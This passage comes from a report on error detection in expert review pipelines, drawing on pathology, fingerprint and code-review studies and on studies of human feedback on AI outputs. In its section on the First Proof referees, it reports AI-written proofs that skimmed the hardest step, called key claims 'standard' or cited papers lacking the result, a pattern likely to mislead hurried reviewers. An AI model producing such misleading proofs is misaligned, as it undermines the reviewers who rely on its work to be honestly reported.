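Second reviewers' reluctance to object helps when they can overrule earlier work themselves, because they introduce fewer errors into correct items. It does harm when an adjudicator checks their objections, because the adjudicator can dismiss false alarms but cannot correct errors that nobody raised. A project with good adjudication should therefore encourage second reviewers to report doubts they would normally keep to themselves.

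The prediction depends on whether reviewers get feedback on their accuracy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave people this feedback after every item. Repeatedly learning that there was no target seems to teach people not to expect one. Without such feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes shift the other way, widening a category to include borderline cases as examples of it become rarer.

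Second-tier reviewers seldom learn immediately whether a verdict was right, so their threshold may shift less than it does in many experiments. Some may also start objecting to trivial matters because few real errors are left. But radiologists usually wait for follow-up tests to learn whether they were right, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic. The direction of the effect in expert feedback remains uncertain. A developer could look for it by tracking detection and false alarms together as the batches get cleaner.

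### Remedies

Evidence for limiting session length is limited. British guidance has recommended a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening, and European rules require one every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. But in one study, baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and stop when they liked found the same share of simulated threats as those who worked the usual 20. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers work through up to 200 cases and choose their own breaks. Short compulsory sessions could increase false alarms, which were most common just after a break.

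Reordering did not help in the mammogram trial, and it would probably help only a little with long items. If two reviewers had the detection rates from Fregnan and colleagues' experiment and missed defects independently, reading the files in opposite orders would reduce the share of defects that both miss from 28 to 26 percent. Shuffling the criteria of a rubric takes almost no effort, so it may still be worth doing. Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting the most error-prone part first, which would make better use of the effect if somebody knows which part that is, but they did not test this.

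Researchers have had trouble reducing the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Studies disagree about whether having two people search reduces the effect. The second person may be just as reluctant as the first to report a rare target.

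Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the work instead, much as some airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T, each followed by immediate feedback, into the 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without a significant increase in false alarms. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, the share of targets found rose from 68 to 76 percent.

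The benefit did not extend to kinds of targets that Becker and colleagues never planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often and did not inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. If this carries over to expert review, planting arithmetic slips will make reviewers better at finding arithmetic slips but not misapplied theorems. The planted errors would have to cover all the kinds that matter, including the rare ones.

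Planting errors to measure detection can also distort the measurement. If 50 planted errors make reviewers expect more errors, they will find a larger share than usual, and the developer will overestimate how well routine review works. A developer who wants only to measure detection should plant few errors in each batch and collect results over many batches, as Evans and colleagues did over nine months. To keep reviewers alert, a developer should plant more errors and continue for as long as the review runs.

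Another approach is to change the question. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, whether or not a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect. In a later study, the same people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect came back. A feedback project could ask its reviewers to name the weakest step in every answer and have somebody else judge that step. The second person would also see mostly sound steps, so the reluctance might return, but they would at least be examining the step most likely to be wrong.

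## Evidence on anchoring to the first reviewer

In sequential verification, the second reviewer may move towards the first verdict, and the two will then share more errors than the difficulty of the material alone would produce. In a randomised trial with 149 skin pathologists, the pathologists tended to move towards a colleague's diagnosis, sometimes away from a correct one. But fingerprint examiners who saw a colleague's conclusions became more cautious, and programmers who saw a colleague's comment found more errors of the kind it described. The results differ partly because participants saw different things. A comment that points to a specific error helps a reviewer search, whereas a bare verdict on an ambiguous item mostly gives them a reason to agree.

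### Why a second reviewer might agree

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little. Suppose one grader gives a proof 0.9 out of 1. A second grader, who would have given it 0.4 alone, sees this score and gives it 0.7. That may be anchoring, or the second grader may be deferring to rank, for example if the first is a well-known professor. They may also have read less carefully because somebody had already checked the proof. Or they may have treated the first score as evidence, which is reasonable if the first grader is usually right.

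The explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the first grader's name would reduce deference to rank but leave the first score visible. Asking for a worked solution would make it harder for the second reviewer to skim. A reviewer who reasonably relies on a colleague's evidence isn't making a mistake, but errors can still get through. Most of the studies below cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each would move the second verdict in the same direction.

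### Comments that point to an error

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing an earlier reviewer's comment makes programmers look only for the kind of bug it mentions. They asked 85 developers to review one of two short Java programs. Each program contained three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that correctly pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other similar bug and how many found the bug of a different kind.

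In one program, the comment was about a missing check for an empty ("null") input. Reviewers seldom look for this because they expect other parts of the program to prevent empty inputs.

| Bug | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The comment greatly improved the search for similar bugs. In the other program, the comment was about a kind of bug that developers normally look for, and it made no clear difference to the search for either kind of bug.

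Spadini and colleagues found no significant evidence that the comment distracted people from other bugs, and they suggest that shared comments may make review more effective than separate reviews. Their sample is too small to rule out distraction. For the different kind of bug in the table, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 percentage points in the detection rate to a rise of about 11.

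The experiment also provides little evidence about anchoring to a verdict. The visible comment correctly reported a fault, which gave the next reviewer a reason to search harder. A comment that the code looked fine could have had the opposite effect. In an observational study cited by Spadini and colleagues, Thongtanunam and Hassan examined votes on tens of thousands of code changes in real projects. They found an association between how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone a change was to defects, although other factors mattered more. Reviewers may agree because they can all see that a change is good or bad, so this association does not show that earlier votes influenced later ones.

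A feedback project could have the second reviewer read the item and record any errors before seeing the first reviewer's comments. The second reviewer could then read the comments and check the item again, looking for other examples of any unusual kind of mistake the first reviewer had noticed.

### Revising an earlier score

Reviewers may also anchor to their own previous judgement, which is a separate question from whether they follow a colleague. This matters when a project returns a repaired item to the people who criticised it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of anchoring in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, with 108 computer science researchers who had a doctorate or were working towards one.

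All participants reviewed the same invented paper, but one figure differed between the groups. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method clearly improved on the starting point. The experimental group saw a frozen frame in which the method showed almost no improvement. After the experimental group submitted their scores, the researchers told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the full version and let them revise their scores. Blaming a technical fault meant that reviewers had no reason to punish the paper's supposed authors for a mistake.

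The frozen graph lowered the initial scores. In random pairs of one reviewer from each group, with ties split evenly, the control reviewer scored the paper's evaluation higher 64 percent of the time. After the revisions, this share fell to 49 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the groups no longer differed. For the overall scores, the share fell from 59 to 50 percent.

This is fairly good evidence that experts can abandon a judgement when they learn its basis was false. However, if the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate amount of anchoring. The correction was also unusually clear, whereas an annotator who receives a repaired rubric often has to decide whether the repair worked, and may be less willing to change their mind.

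Evidence on how academic reviewers respond to each other is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47 percent of reviewers updated their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers, who were fictitious. Several studies of grant applications found that discussion greatly reduced disagreement. But a randomised trial at ICML, a machine learning conference, found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions. None of these results alone shows whether the final scores were better or worse, since a reviewer who changes a score may have learned something from a colleague.

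### Second opinions from pathologists and fingerprint examiners

The clearest evidence that a colleague's verdict influences experts comes from skin biopsies. When a pathologist examines a mole or a suspected melanoma, a second specialist often gives an opinion, usually knowing the original diagnosis. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) tested how this knowledge affects the second opinion in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*.

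Each of the 149 specialists examined 18 specimens without seeing any earlier diagnosis and placed them in one of five classes, from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they examined the same specimens again, and for a random selection of cases they saw a diagnosis by another qualified specialist. These diagnoses were genuine, but the researchers always chose one that was more severe or less severe than the participant's first reading. For the remaining cases, the researchers told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

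The remaining cases matter because doctors often disagree with their own earlier readings. Compared with this normal rate of change, participants were 52 percent more likely to move to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis, and 38 percent more likely to move to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one. For example, if a doctor would otherwise have raised the severity in 20 percent of cases, seeing a colleague's more severe diagnosis would increase this to about 30 percent. That is close to the "moderate" level in the dependence formulas that nuclear safety analysts use.

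The doctors judged their own susceptibility poorly. Those who had said in advance that earlier diagnoses influenced them "not at all" showed similar trends. Most participants preferred to have the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion.

Seeing a colleague's diagnosis also led some doctors away from correct readings. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, a medical news article on the trial, reports that a more severe diagnosis from a colleague made doctors 96 percent more likely to raise the severity of their own if their first reading had been correct, and 46 percent more likely if it had been wrong. This doesn't show that correct doctors were easier to sway, because the margins of error overlap and a large relative increase can start from a small base. For example, a 96 percent increase could mean going from 10 to about 20 percent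 of cases, and a 46 percent increase could mean going from 30 to about 44 percent.

The design also made some harm unavoidable, because the colleague always disagreed with the participant and so was wrong whenever the participant had been right. In ordinary practice, many first diagnoses are correct and would sometimes lead a mistaken second doctor to the right answer. The trial therefore shows that a first diagnosis sways experts and that they can't reliably resist a wrong one, but not that second opinions would be less accurate on average. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the researchers thought notes from the first phase could have led some participants to ignore the colleague's diagnosis, so the effect may be larger in practice.

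Fingerprint examiners reacted differently. Normally, a second examiner verifies the first one's conclusion about whether a crime-scene mark matches a known person's print. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen saw an official report and conclusions attributed to an internationally recognised expert working on a real case. Twelve saw conclusions from an unnamed examiner with ordinary training, and 15 saw none.

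The specialists who saw conclusions gave fewer definite answers than those who did not, and made fewer errors. They seem to have become reluctant to declare a match. The researchers repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, who did tend to follow wrong conclusions. The students made 46 errors, compared with four by the specialists who had seen conclusions, which is at least three times as many errors per person.

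The pathologists and the fingerprint specialists may have differed partly because they had different answers open to them. A fingerprint examiner who doubts a colleague's conclusion can call the comparison inconclusive, which neither endorses nor contradicts it, whereas the pathologists had to choose a class. The fingerprint specialists may also have been on their guard, because their profession was already debating bias when Langenburg and colleagues did their study. With only 12 to 16 people in each group, that study could not have detected small effects.

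Other experiments suggest that fingerprint examiners can be misled. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave five experts pairs of prints that those same experts had matched at work in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that every pair matched. *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006), a summary of research by Dror's group, reports that examiners made inconsistent decisions and were vulnerable to misleading background information. Such information can include much more than a colleague's verdict, so the research is only indirect evidence on sequential verification.

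### The Mayfield fingerprint

A well-known failure of expert verification followed the March 2004 train bombings in Madrid, which killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search of the FBI's database produced a list of similar prints, and an examiner matched the fingerprint to one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian man.

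The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure had biased the second examiner in the Mayfield case. He was an experienced retired examiner on contract who did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no record of his reasoning. People often cite the case as an example of reviewers rubber-stamping a colleague's mistake, and an international panel of fingerprint experts came to much the same view after a shorter investigation. The panel said that knowledge of the first conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations.

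The evidence of influence is stronger for the unit chief, who admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased him. He had reviewed their results without fully examining the evidence himself. His review was not a formal verification, but many reviewers in feedback projects do something similar when they read a colleague's explanation and check whether it sounds right.

A fourth expert, whom the court appointed to examine the print independently, also wrongly matched it to Mayfield. He had no reason to protect the FBI's examiners, but he knew their conclusion and later described the moment when he "shifted toward agreement" with it. The inspectors regarded his error as a sign that the print itself was misleading. Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were unusually alike. Of the 15 points of similarity that the first examiner charted between the print and Mayfield's finger, ten also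 corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger.

The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. The inspectors concluded that examiners had looked at Mayfield's clear print and then read its features into blurred parts of the mark. This is also a kind of anchoring, but to reference material instead of a colleague. A grader who reads a model answer before an AI's proof could make the same mistake and think the proof includes a step that appears only in the model answer, even if the first grader's verdict is hidden.

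FBI examiners told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that a second examiner hardly ever declined to verify a match. The unit chief had not had to settle any such dispute since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful because they knew that somebody would check their work, but the Inspector General's office also raised the possibility that verification was not a significant screen for errors. A developer whose second reviewers almost never object faces the same uncertainty, and could resolve it by planting wrong verdicts among the items those reviewers receive.

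The laboratory also had a chance to correct the error before the arrest. In April, the Spanish police reported that they did not think the print was Mayfield's, but the FBI stood by its conclusion. The inspectors said the laboratory should have found out the full basis for the disagreement and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. Feedback projects could apply both steps to adjudication. A project lead who has already approved an item is a poor choice to rule on an objection to it.

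### What a swayed verdict costs a pipeline

A reviewer who uses a colleague's verdict sensibly can still make a pipeline worse. In the earlier adjudication example, two reviewers and an adjudicator are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. When the two reviewers don't see each other's verdicts, they disagree on 320 items.

Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first verdict. When the two would have disagreed, the second reviewer can't tell who is right and adopts the first verdict half the time.

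| Out of 1,000 items | Second reviewer works blind | Second reviewer sees the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer's verdicts that are right | 800 | 800 |
| Disagreements sent to the adjudicator | 320 | 160 |
| Items that both reviewers get wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Items wrong after adjudication | 104 | 152 |

The second reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, because the good and bad changes of mind cancel out. But the number of errors the adjudicator never sees has tripled. A project that measured each reviewer's accuracy separately would not detect this, and its agreement rate would have risen from 68 to 84 percent.

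Blind review leaves about a third fewer errors but needs 2,320 judgements instead of 2,160. That is about 7 percent more time if every judgement takes equally long. But checking somebody's answer is often quicker than producing one. If the second reviewer needs half as long when the first verdict is visible, blind review takes about 40 percent more time. The extra time is easier to justify for a test set that a developer will use for years than for one preference among 40,000.

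The calculation also favours blind review by assuming that errors are independent. If both reviewers would have made most of the same errors anyway, hiding the first verdict helps much less, as the court-appointed expert's mistake in the Mayfield case suggests. The calculation also ignores the benefit of specific comments. The developers in Spadini and colleagues' study rarely found the missing check for an empty input unless somebody had pointed out a similar one, so two blind reviewers would probably both have missed it.

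### When the first verdict pulls hardest

A first verdict probably has most influence on ambiguous items, where a reviewer can't easily show that it is wrong. For example, *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared specialists' single readings of skin biopsies with an expert consensus. The specialists misclassified 69 percent of moderately abnormal moles, 44 percent of early invasive melanomas and 26 percent of more advanced ones. A doctor who sees a colleague's diagnosis of a moderately abnormal mole therefore has good reason to doubt their own.

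In feedback data, grades for open-ended answers and judgements about whether a proof is "essentially complete" are closer to these cases than a wrong sum is. Blind review should therefore help most on these items, but blind reviewers will also disagree about them most often, so adjudication will take up more of the budget. A developer who saves money by showing second reviewers the first verdict may lose the most accuracy on the hardest judgements.

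The evidence on seniority is weaker. The FBI unit chief explained his bias by his high regard for his colleagues, and a member of the international panel worried that an ordinary examiner might not feel comfortable contradicting a supervisor. Langenburg and colleagues varied the prestige of the source, but their specialists became cautious instead of following the source. It still makes sense to hide the first reviewer's name, since doing so takes almost no effort and the second reviewer seldom needs to know the name.

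Reviewers are also more exposed to anchoring if they can finish a review without doing the task themselves. A reviewer who has solved the problem can compare their own answer with the first one, whereas someone who reads a fluent solution may notice only that each sentence follows from the last. None of the experiments above isolated this effect. The FBI's unit chief only reviewed the results, while the second examiner apparently made a proper comparison and still got it wrong. This contrast suggests that doing the task reduces one source of error but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

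Finally, reviewers can be worse off for disagreeing. At the FBI, any difference between examiner and verifier went to a supervisor, who might decide that one of them had made an error. The inspectors thought this could discourage a verifier from declining to confirm a match. The same could happen in a feedback project that counts overturned objections against its reviewers, or that pays them per finished item when disputes take extra time.

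### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest protection is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see anyone else's. *DataSpace*, the test of AI agents that work with collections of data files, applies this rule strictly. At least two reviewers receive each task's question and files, but not the reference answer or the database query that produced it. Each reviewer must submit a full table of results, cite the place in the files that supports their answer, explain how they interpreted the question and rate their confidence on a five-point scale.

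The system then locks the submission and shows the reference answer. The reviewer marks it as a match, a mismatch or "unsure", and recommends passing, repairing or removing the task. Each reviewer also separately writes the scoring rules, such as how far to round a number and whether row order matters. Reviewers see each other's judgements only after locking both stages. A task passes only if every reviewer accepts the reference answer and they all wrote the same scoring rules.

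Reviewers who have made an independent mistake will notice that their answer doesn't match the reference and can look for the cause. If their answer is right, they can't easily approve a wrong reference. The second stage is less protected, because reviewers may see the reference and decide that their own answer was the mistaken one. The locked record at least preserves the original answer, so a later auditor can see how often this happened.

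After a repair, the same reviewers check the new version. They are no longer blind, because they know the old reference answer and have discussed its faults. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that experts can revise their views after a clear correction, but the FBI case is a reason to bring in a new reviewer when the dispute has been hard to settle.

The main cost is expert time. The published figures for building a DataSpace task are about $0.92 in model fees for writing documents and $0.58 for a video, excluding expert review. If solving a task took an hour, two blind solutions for each of the 410 published tasks would take 820 hours, before any repairs or work on rejected tasks. At $100 an hour, that would be $82,000, more than a hundred times the model fees. The method also needs tasks that a reviewer can solve in a reasonable time, so it suits a question with a definite table of results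 much better than a research-level proof that took its author several weeks.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI laboratory required examiners to analyse a crime-scene mark and document its features before looking at any known print, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in 2011 in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*. This makes it harder for examiners to read features of the known print back into the mark. Graders could follow the same order by listing the steps and gaps in an AI's proof before opening the model answer.

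The laboratory requires blind verification when its conclusion rests on a single mark, as it did with Mayfield. In the presentation *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, FBI examiner Gische explains that the blind verifier does not know the first examiner's conclusion or identity, or anything about the case. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the laboratory had also announced that it would add non-matching decoys. Without decoys, a verifier who receives only matches can guess the first examiner's conclusion from the request itself. Feedback projects have the same problem if they send only accepted items to the second reviewer. To fix it, they would need to include some items that the first reviewer rejected.

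A developer with a limited budget could use blind review for ambiguous items and a random sample of the rest. For the other items, the second reviewer could write down a provisional verdict and the main reason for it before seeing the first reviewer's verdict, which takes much less time than writing a full solution. The random sample would also let the developer directly measure how much the first verdict influences the second reviewer. If reviewers find 60 percent of known errors when working blind but only 45 percent when they can see that a colleague has passed the item, then seeing the verdict reduces the number of errors they find by a quarter.

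## Studies of human feedback on AI outputs

AI developers and their vendors publish very little about how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of training on human feedback. As of 2026, nobody had released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. One reason is probably that vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data.

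Most existing measurements come from research projects that built data sets for testing AI models. Many errors remained in these data sets after review. In one project, about a quarter of the items were still wrong after a second expert had checked them. In another, a single annotator found only about a fifth of the known factual errors in medical answers. None of the projects measured what share of errors a commercial vendor's reviewers catch.

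### Errors left after quality assurance

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, had experts fill in a rubric about 100 papers on new data sets. The rubric asked, for example, whether people or AI models had produced the labels. One expert completed it for each paper, and a second checked and corrected the answers. The researchers then re-annotated 100 items using the outputs of an AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that 26 percent were still wrong. In many of these, the experts had recorded human annotations as the work of a model.

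With only 100 items, the true error rate after the check could be anywhere from about 18 to 36 percent. The second expert's detection rate is also unknown, because Winata and colleagues don't report how many mistakes that expert corrected. If 40 items were wrong before the check and 26 after it, the second expert caught 14 of the 40, or 35 percent. If 30 were wrong before it, the expert caught only four, or 13 percent. GPT-4.1 mini made similar mistakes and may have led the researchers to overlook some errors during the re-annotation or see others that weren't there.

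*Cracks in the Foundation* (Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 12,896 photographs of bridges and other structures in which an outside vendor outlined cracks, rust and other damage. The vendor checked its own work before delivery. The buyer's reviewers, trained by civil engineers, then examined 10 percent of the images in each batch. They sent the whole batch back if more than 10 percent of the marked defects were false or more than 10 percent of the real ones were missing.

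Eight of the 15 batches failed, although the vendor had already checked all of them. In the worst cases, 49 percent of the marked defects were false or 42 percent of the real ones were missing. Re-annotation and correction produced 47,795 changes to 2,922 images, or about 16 per image. Many changes only moved the outline of a defect that the vendor had found, so the total overstates how many defects the vendor got wrong.

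Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the marked defects in the accepted batches are false and that about 4 percent of the real defects are unmarked. They got these figures by applying the error rate in the last audited sample to the unaudited images. As with any sampling audit, the estimates are too low if the auditors missed mistakes in the sample. The team also reviewed the first five batches in full, but this only tested whether a 10 percent sample represents a batch, since the same reviewers could have overlooked the same faint rust in both the sample and the full review.

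Labelling cracks is a different skill from grading an AI's answer, but the case still shows that a buyer learns little from hearing that a vendor has done quality assurance. It also shows why it helps to be able to reject a batch, since correcting only the sampled images would have left most of the errors in place.

### Medical experts as adjudicators

In the most detailed study of expert adjudication, *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to patients' questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided them into short sections. The first annotators, a mix of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, marked each section that contained a factual error and explained what was wrong. An AI judge, GPT-5, also looked for errors.

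Medical experts then adjudicated 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or with the AI judge. A separate group of fact-checkers adjudicated the same sections by looking for published evidence.

A single first annotator found about 21 percent of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and about 20 percent of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. Even if three such annotators missed errors independently, together they would find only about half of the errors.

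The true detection rate could be lower, because the adjudicators mostly saw sections that somebody had already flagged, so an error that every annotator and the AI judge had missed would usually not count. It could also be higher, because the adjudicators used a wider definition of error. Some of them counted invented references, for example, although the first annotators had been told that checking references was not part of the task.

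The medical professionals among the first annotators found a smaller share of the errors than the other groups did. This may be because Cecil and Freedman had asked the students and AI researchers to consult at least one source. If so, a developer might gain more from having its experts look things up than from hiring more senior ones.

The medical experts judged each section twice, before and after reading the comments of the annotators and the AI judge. At first, they saw an error in 65 percent of cases, wanted to do more research in 12 percent and saw no error in 22 percent. After reading the comments, they saw an error in nearly all of the cases they had wanted to research and in about a third of those where they had seen none. This raised the share of cases with an error by 20 percentage points.

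The comments may have helped the experts find real mistakes, or led them to see mistakes that weren't there. The study can't separate these effects because no group of experts judged the sections a second time without comments. Annotators also commented only when they thought something was wrong, so the comments were one-sided. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but incorrect comment could sway an expert. The medical experts upheld about 87 percent of the first annotators' objections, while the fact-checkers, who had to find evidence, upheld about 75 percent. Undue influence could explain this gap, but so could clinical knowledge that the fact-checkers lacked.

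Adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two medical experts judged the same 114 sections and gave the same verdict on 81 percent of them, but both said "error" so often that they would have agreed on about 80 percent by chance. Their verdicts were not necessarily random, because nearly all of these sections were disputed, and experts would naturally disagree more than usual on those. The result still suggests that a single adjudicator's decision is a weak basis for a final answer on disputed items.

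Overall ratings hid many of the errors. The first annotators also rated each whole answer for accuracy, and these ratings correlated only modestly (−0.39) with the share of sections that contained errors. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section. This matters for preference data because an annotator can prefer the better of two answers without noticing a mistake in it, and the reward model may then learn to reward that mistake.

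Cecil and Freedman applied the same method to MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labelled medical answers, to find out whether their own annotators were unusual. The AI judge flagged 65 sections that the original experts had left unmarked, and new medical experts found errors in 51 of them. Some of the errors were trivial or arguably outside the original task, such as how an answer classified a cheese that pregnant women might eat. Others could have caused harm, such as a wrong claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

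### Judging open-ended work

Unlike many medical claims, a judgment that one research plan is better than another can't be checked against a source. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies how well AI safety researchers agree on such judgments. Its test has 92 pairs of research proposals, and it estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the test's label 77 percent of the time.

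Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four people independently scored each proposal, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people in different pairs, so that they would not count agreement reached through discussion.

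| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Someone choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and the small fall could easily be due to chance. Agreement rose only when a researcher was strongly confident, from 59 to 68 percent, and that rise could also be due to chance. After discussion, researchers were strongly confident in 65 of 353 comparisons.

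The 77 percent figure describes a selected set of proposals, because the final test includes only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. This is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but a developer who asked the same researchers to compare ordinary pairs should expect agreement much closer to 50 percent.

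Mathematical proofs are easier to judge in principle, because a proof either works or doesn't. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. For its second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected 39 proofs from four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians as referees. Two or three referees graded each proof without knowing which system had written it. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. They used four grades:

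- essentially flawless
- minor revisions, for a few errors that someone could readily correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair
- reject, for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable

To assign either of the two middle grades, a referee has to estimate how hard a repair would be, so two referees can find the same gap and still give different grades. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some answers were so close to the boundary that the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten. The organisers changed the scoring rubric for the third batch, released in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, therefore advises against combining the two batches into one success rate.

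The referees often found that an AI had written out the routine parts of a proof in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. In some proofs, the AI called a key claim "standard" without justifying it, or cited papers that did not contain the result. Such a proof is especially likely to mislead a hurried reviewer, because most of it is careful and correct. Nobody planted errors in the proofs, so the project can't show how many errors the referees missed.

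### Time and working conditions

These research projects gave their reviewers far more time than many annotators probably get. The First Proof referees met for two days and graded about three or four proofs each. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that they took a mathematician hours to decipher. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The project paid its graders.

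The TASTE researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical adjudicators $130 an hour and limited each to four tasks per batch to reduce fatigue. Their part-time first annotators earned $18 an hour or more and could work up to ten hours a week.

Commercial projects are under different pressures. Lambert describes vendors that plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and buyers who can't easily postpone a delivery, because preference data works best when it compares answers from the model in training. Some vendors delivered what they had agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's account, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. Still, a buyer who needs the data this week has a strong reason to accept a doubtful batch.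 Farronato and colleagues, who spent five years on their data set, had time to send more than half of their batches back.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

One way to distinguish an error from a legitimate disagreement is to ask whether either person would change their mind after hearing the other's reasons. A label is an error if the person who gave it would withdraw it after seeing the relevant facts, while a disagreement is legitimate if two qualified people would both keep their views.

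Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined 200 AI-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Experts with doctoral-level training had already labelled each solution step by step. Five of the 42 solutions labelled valid were invalid, which a human expert independently confirmed. One of the five assumed that when a rectangle is divided into smaller ones under the problem's rules, every cut must run all the way across. A wide rectangle on top of two narrow ones is a conclusive counterexample, so the original label was wrong.

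Other cases are less clear. The reviewers of the bridge photographs sometimes couldn't tell whether a dark line was a crack or a shadow. That question has a right answer, but the photograph may not show enough to settle it. A disagreement over two research proposals may have no right answer. In TASTE, talking through disagreements did not bring the separate pairs of researchers closer together overall, which suggests that misreading caused only a small part of their disagreement.

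Most pipelines don't record whether a disagreement is a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, or a real difference of opinion. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their data can't separate the two. A project that treats every disagreement as an error will remove legitimate views along with the mistakes.

Suppose 60 percent of qualified doctors would recommend a cautious treatment for a certain kind of patient, 40 percent would recommend a more aggressive one, and both choices are defensible. The table shows how different rules affect the final labels if the project picks its doctors at random.

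| Rule | Items kept | Final labels favouring caution |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor decides | 100% | 60% |
| Majority of three doctors | 100% | 65% |
| Keep the item only if two doctors agree | 52% | 69% |
| Keep the item only if three doctors agree | 28% | 77% |

Under the strictest rule, the minority view falls from 40 to 23 percent of the labels, although no doctor has changed their mind. The project would also report perfect agreement on the items it kept.

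Builders of test sets often deliberately exclude items on which reviewers disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI graders based on the second batch of First Proof. It includes only proofs that every referee rated essentially flawless or that every referee said needed major revisions. This makes the answer key reliable, but a high score is only weak evidence of how an AI would grade the proofs that divided the referees.

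Relying on consensus can also preserve errors. Cecil and Freedman tried an answer key made up only of sections on which all the first annotators agreed. The annotators had unanimously reported an error in just six sections, so only 2 percent of the AI judge's objections appeared to be correct. After medical experts adjudicated the disputed sections, the figure was 90 percent.

A project can avoid much of this by storing every expert's original judgement and reasons alongside the final label. Somebody can then check later whether the dissenting expert had found a real mistake.

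### What wrong labels do to a reward model

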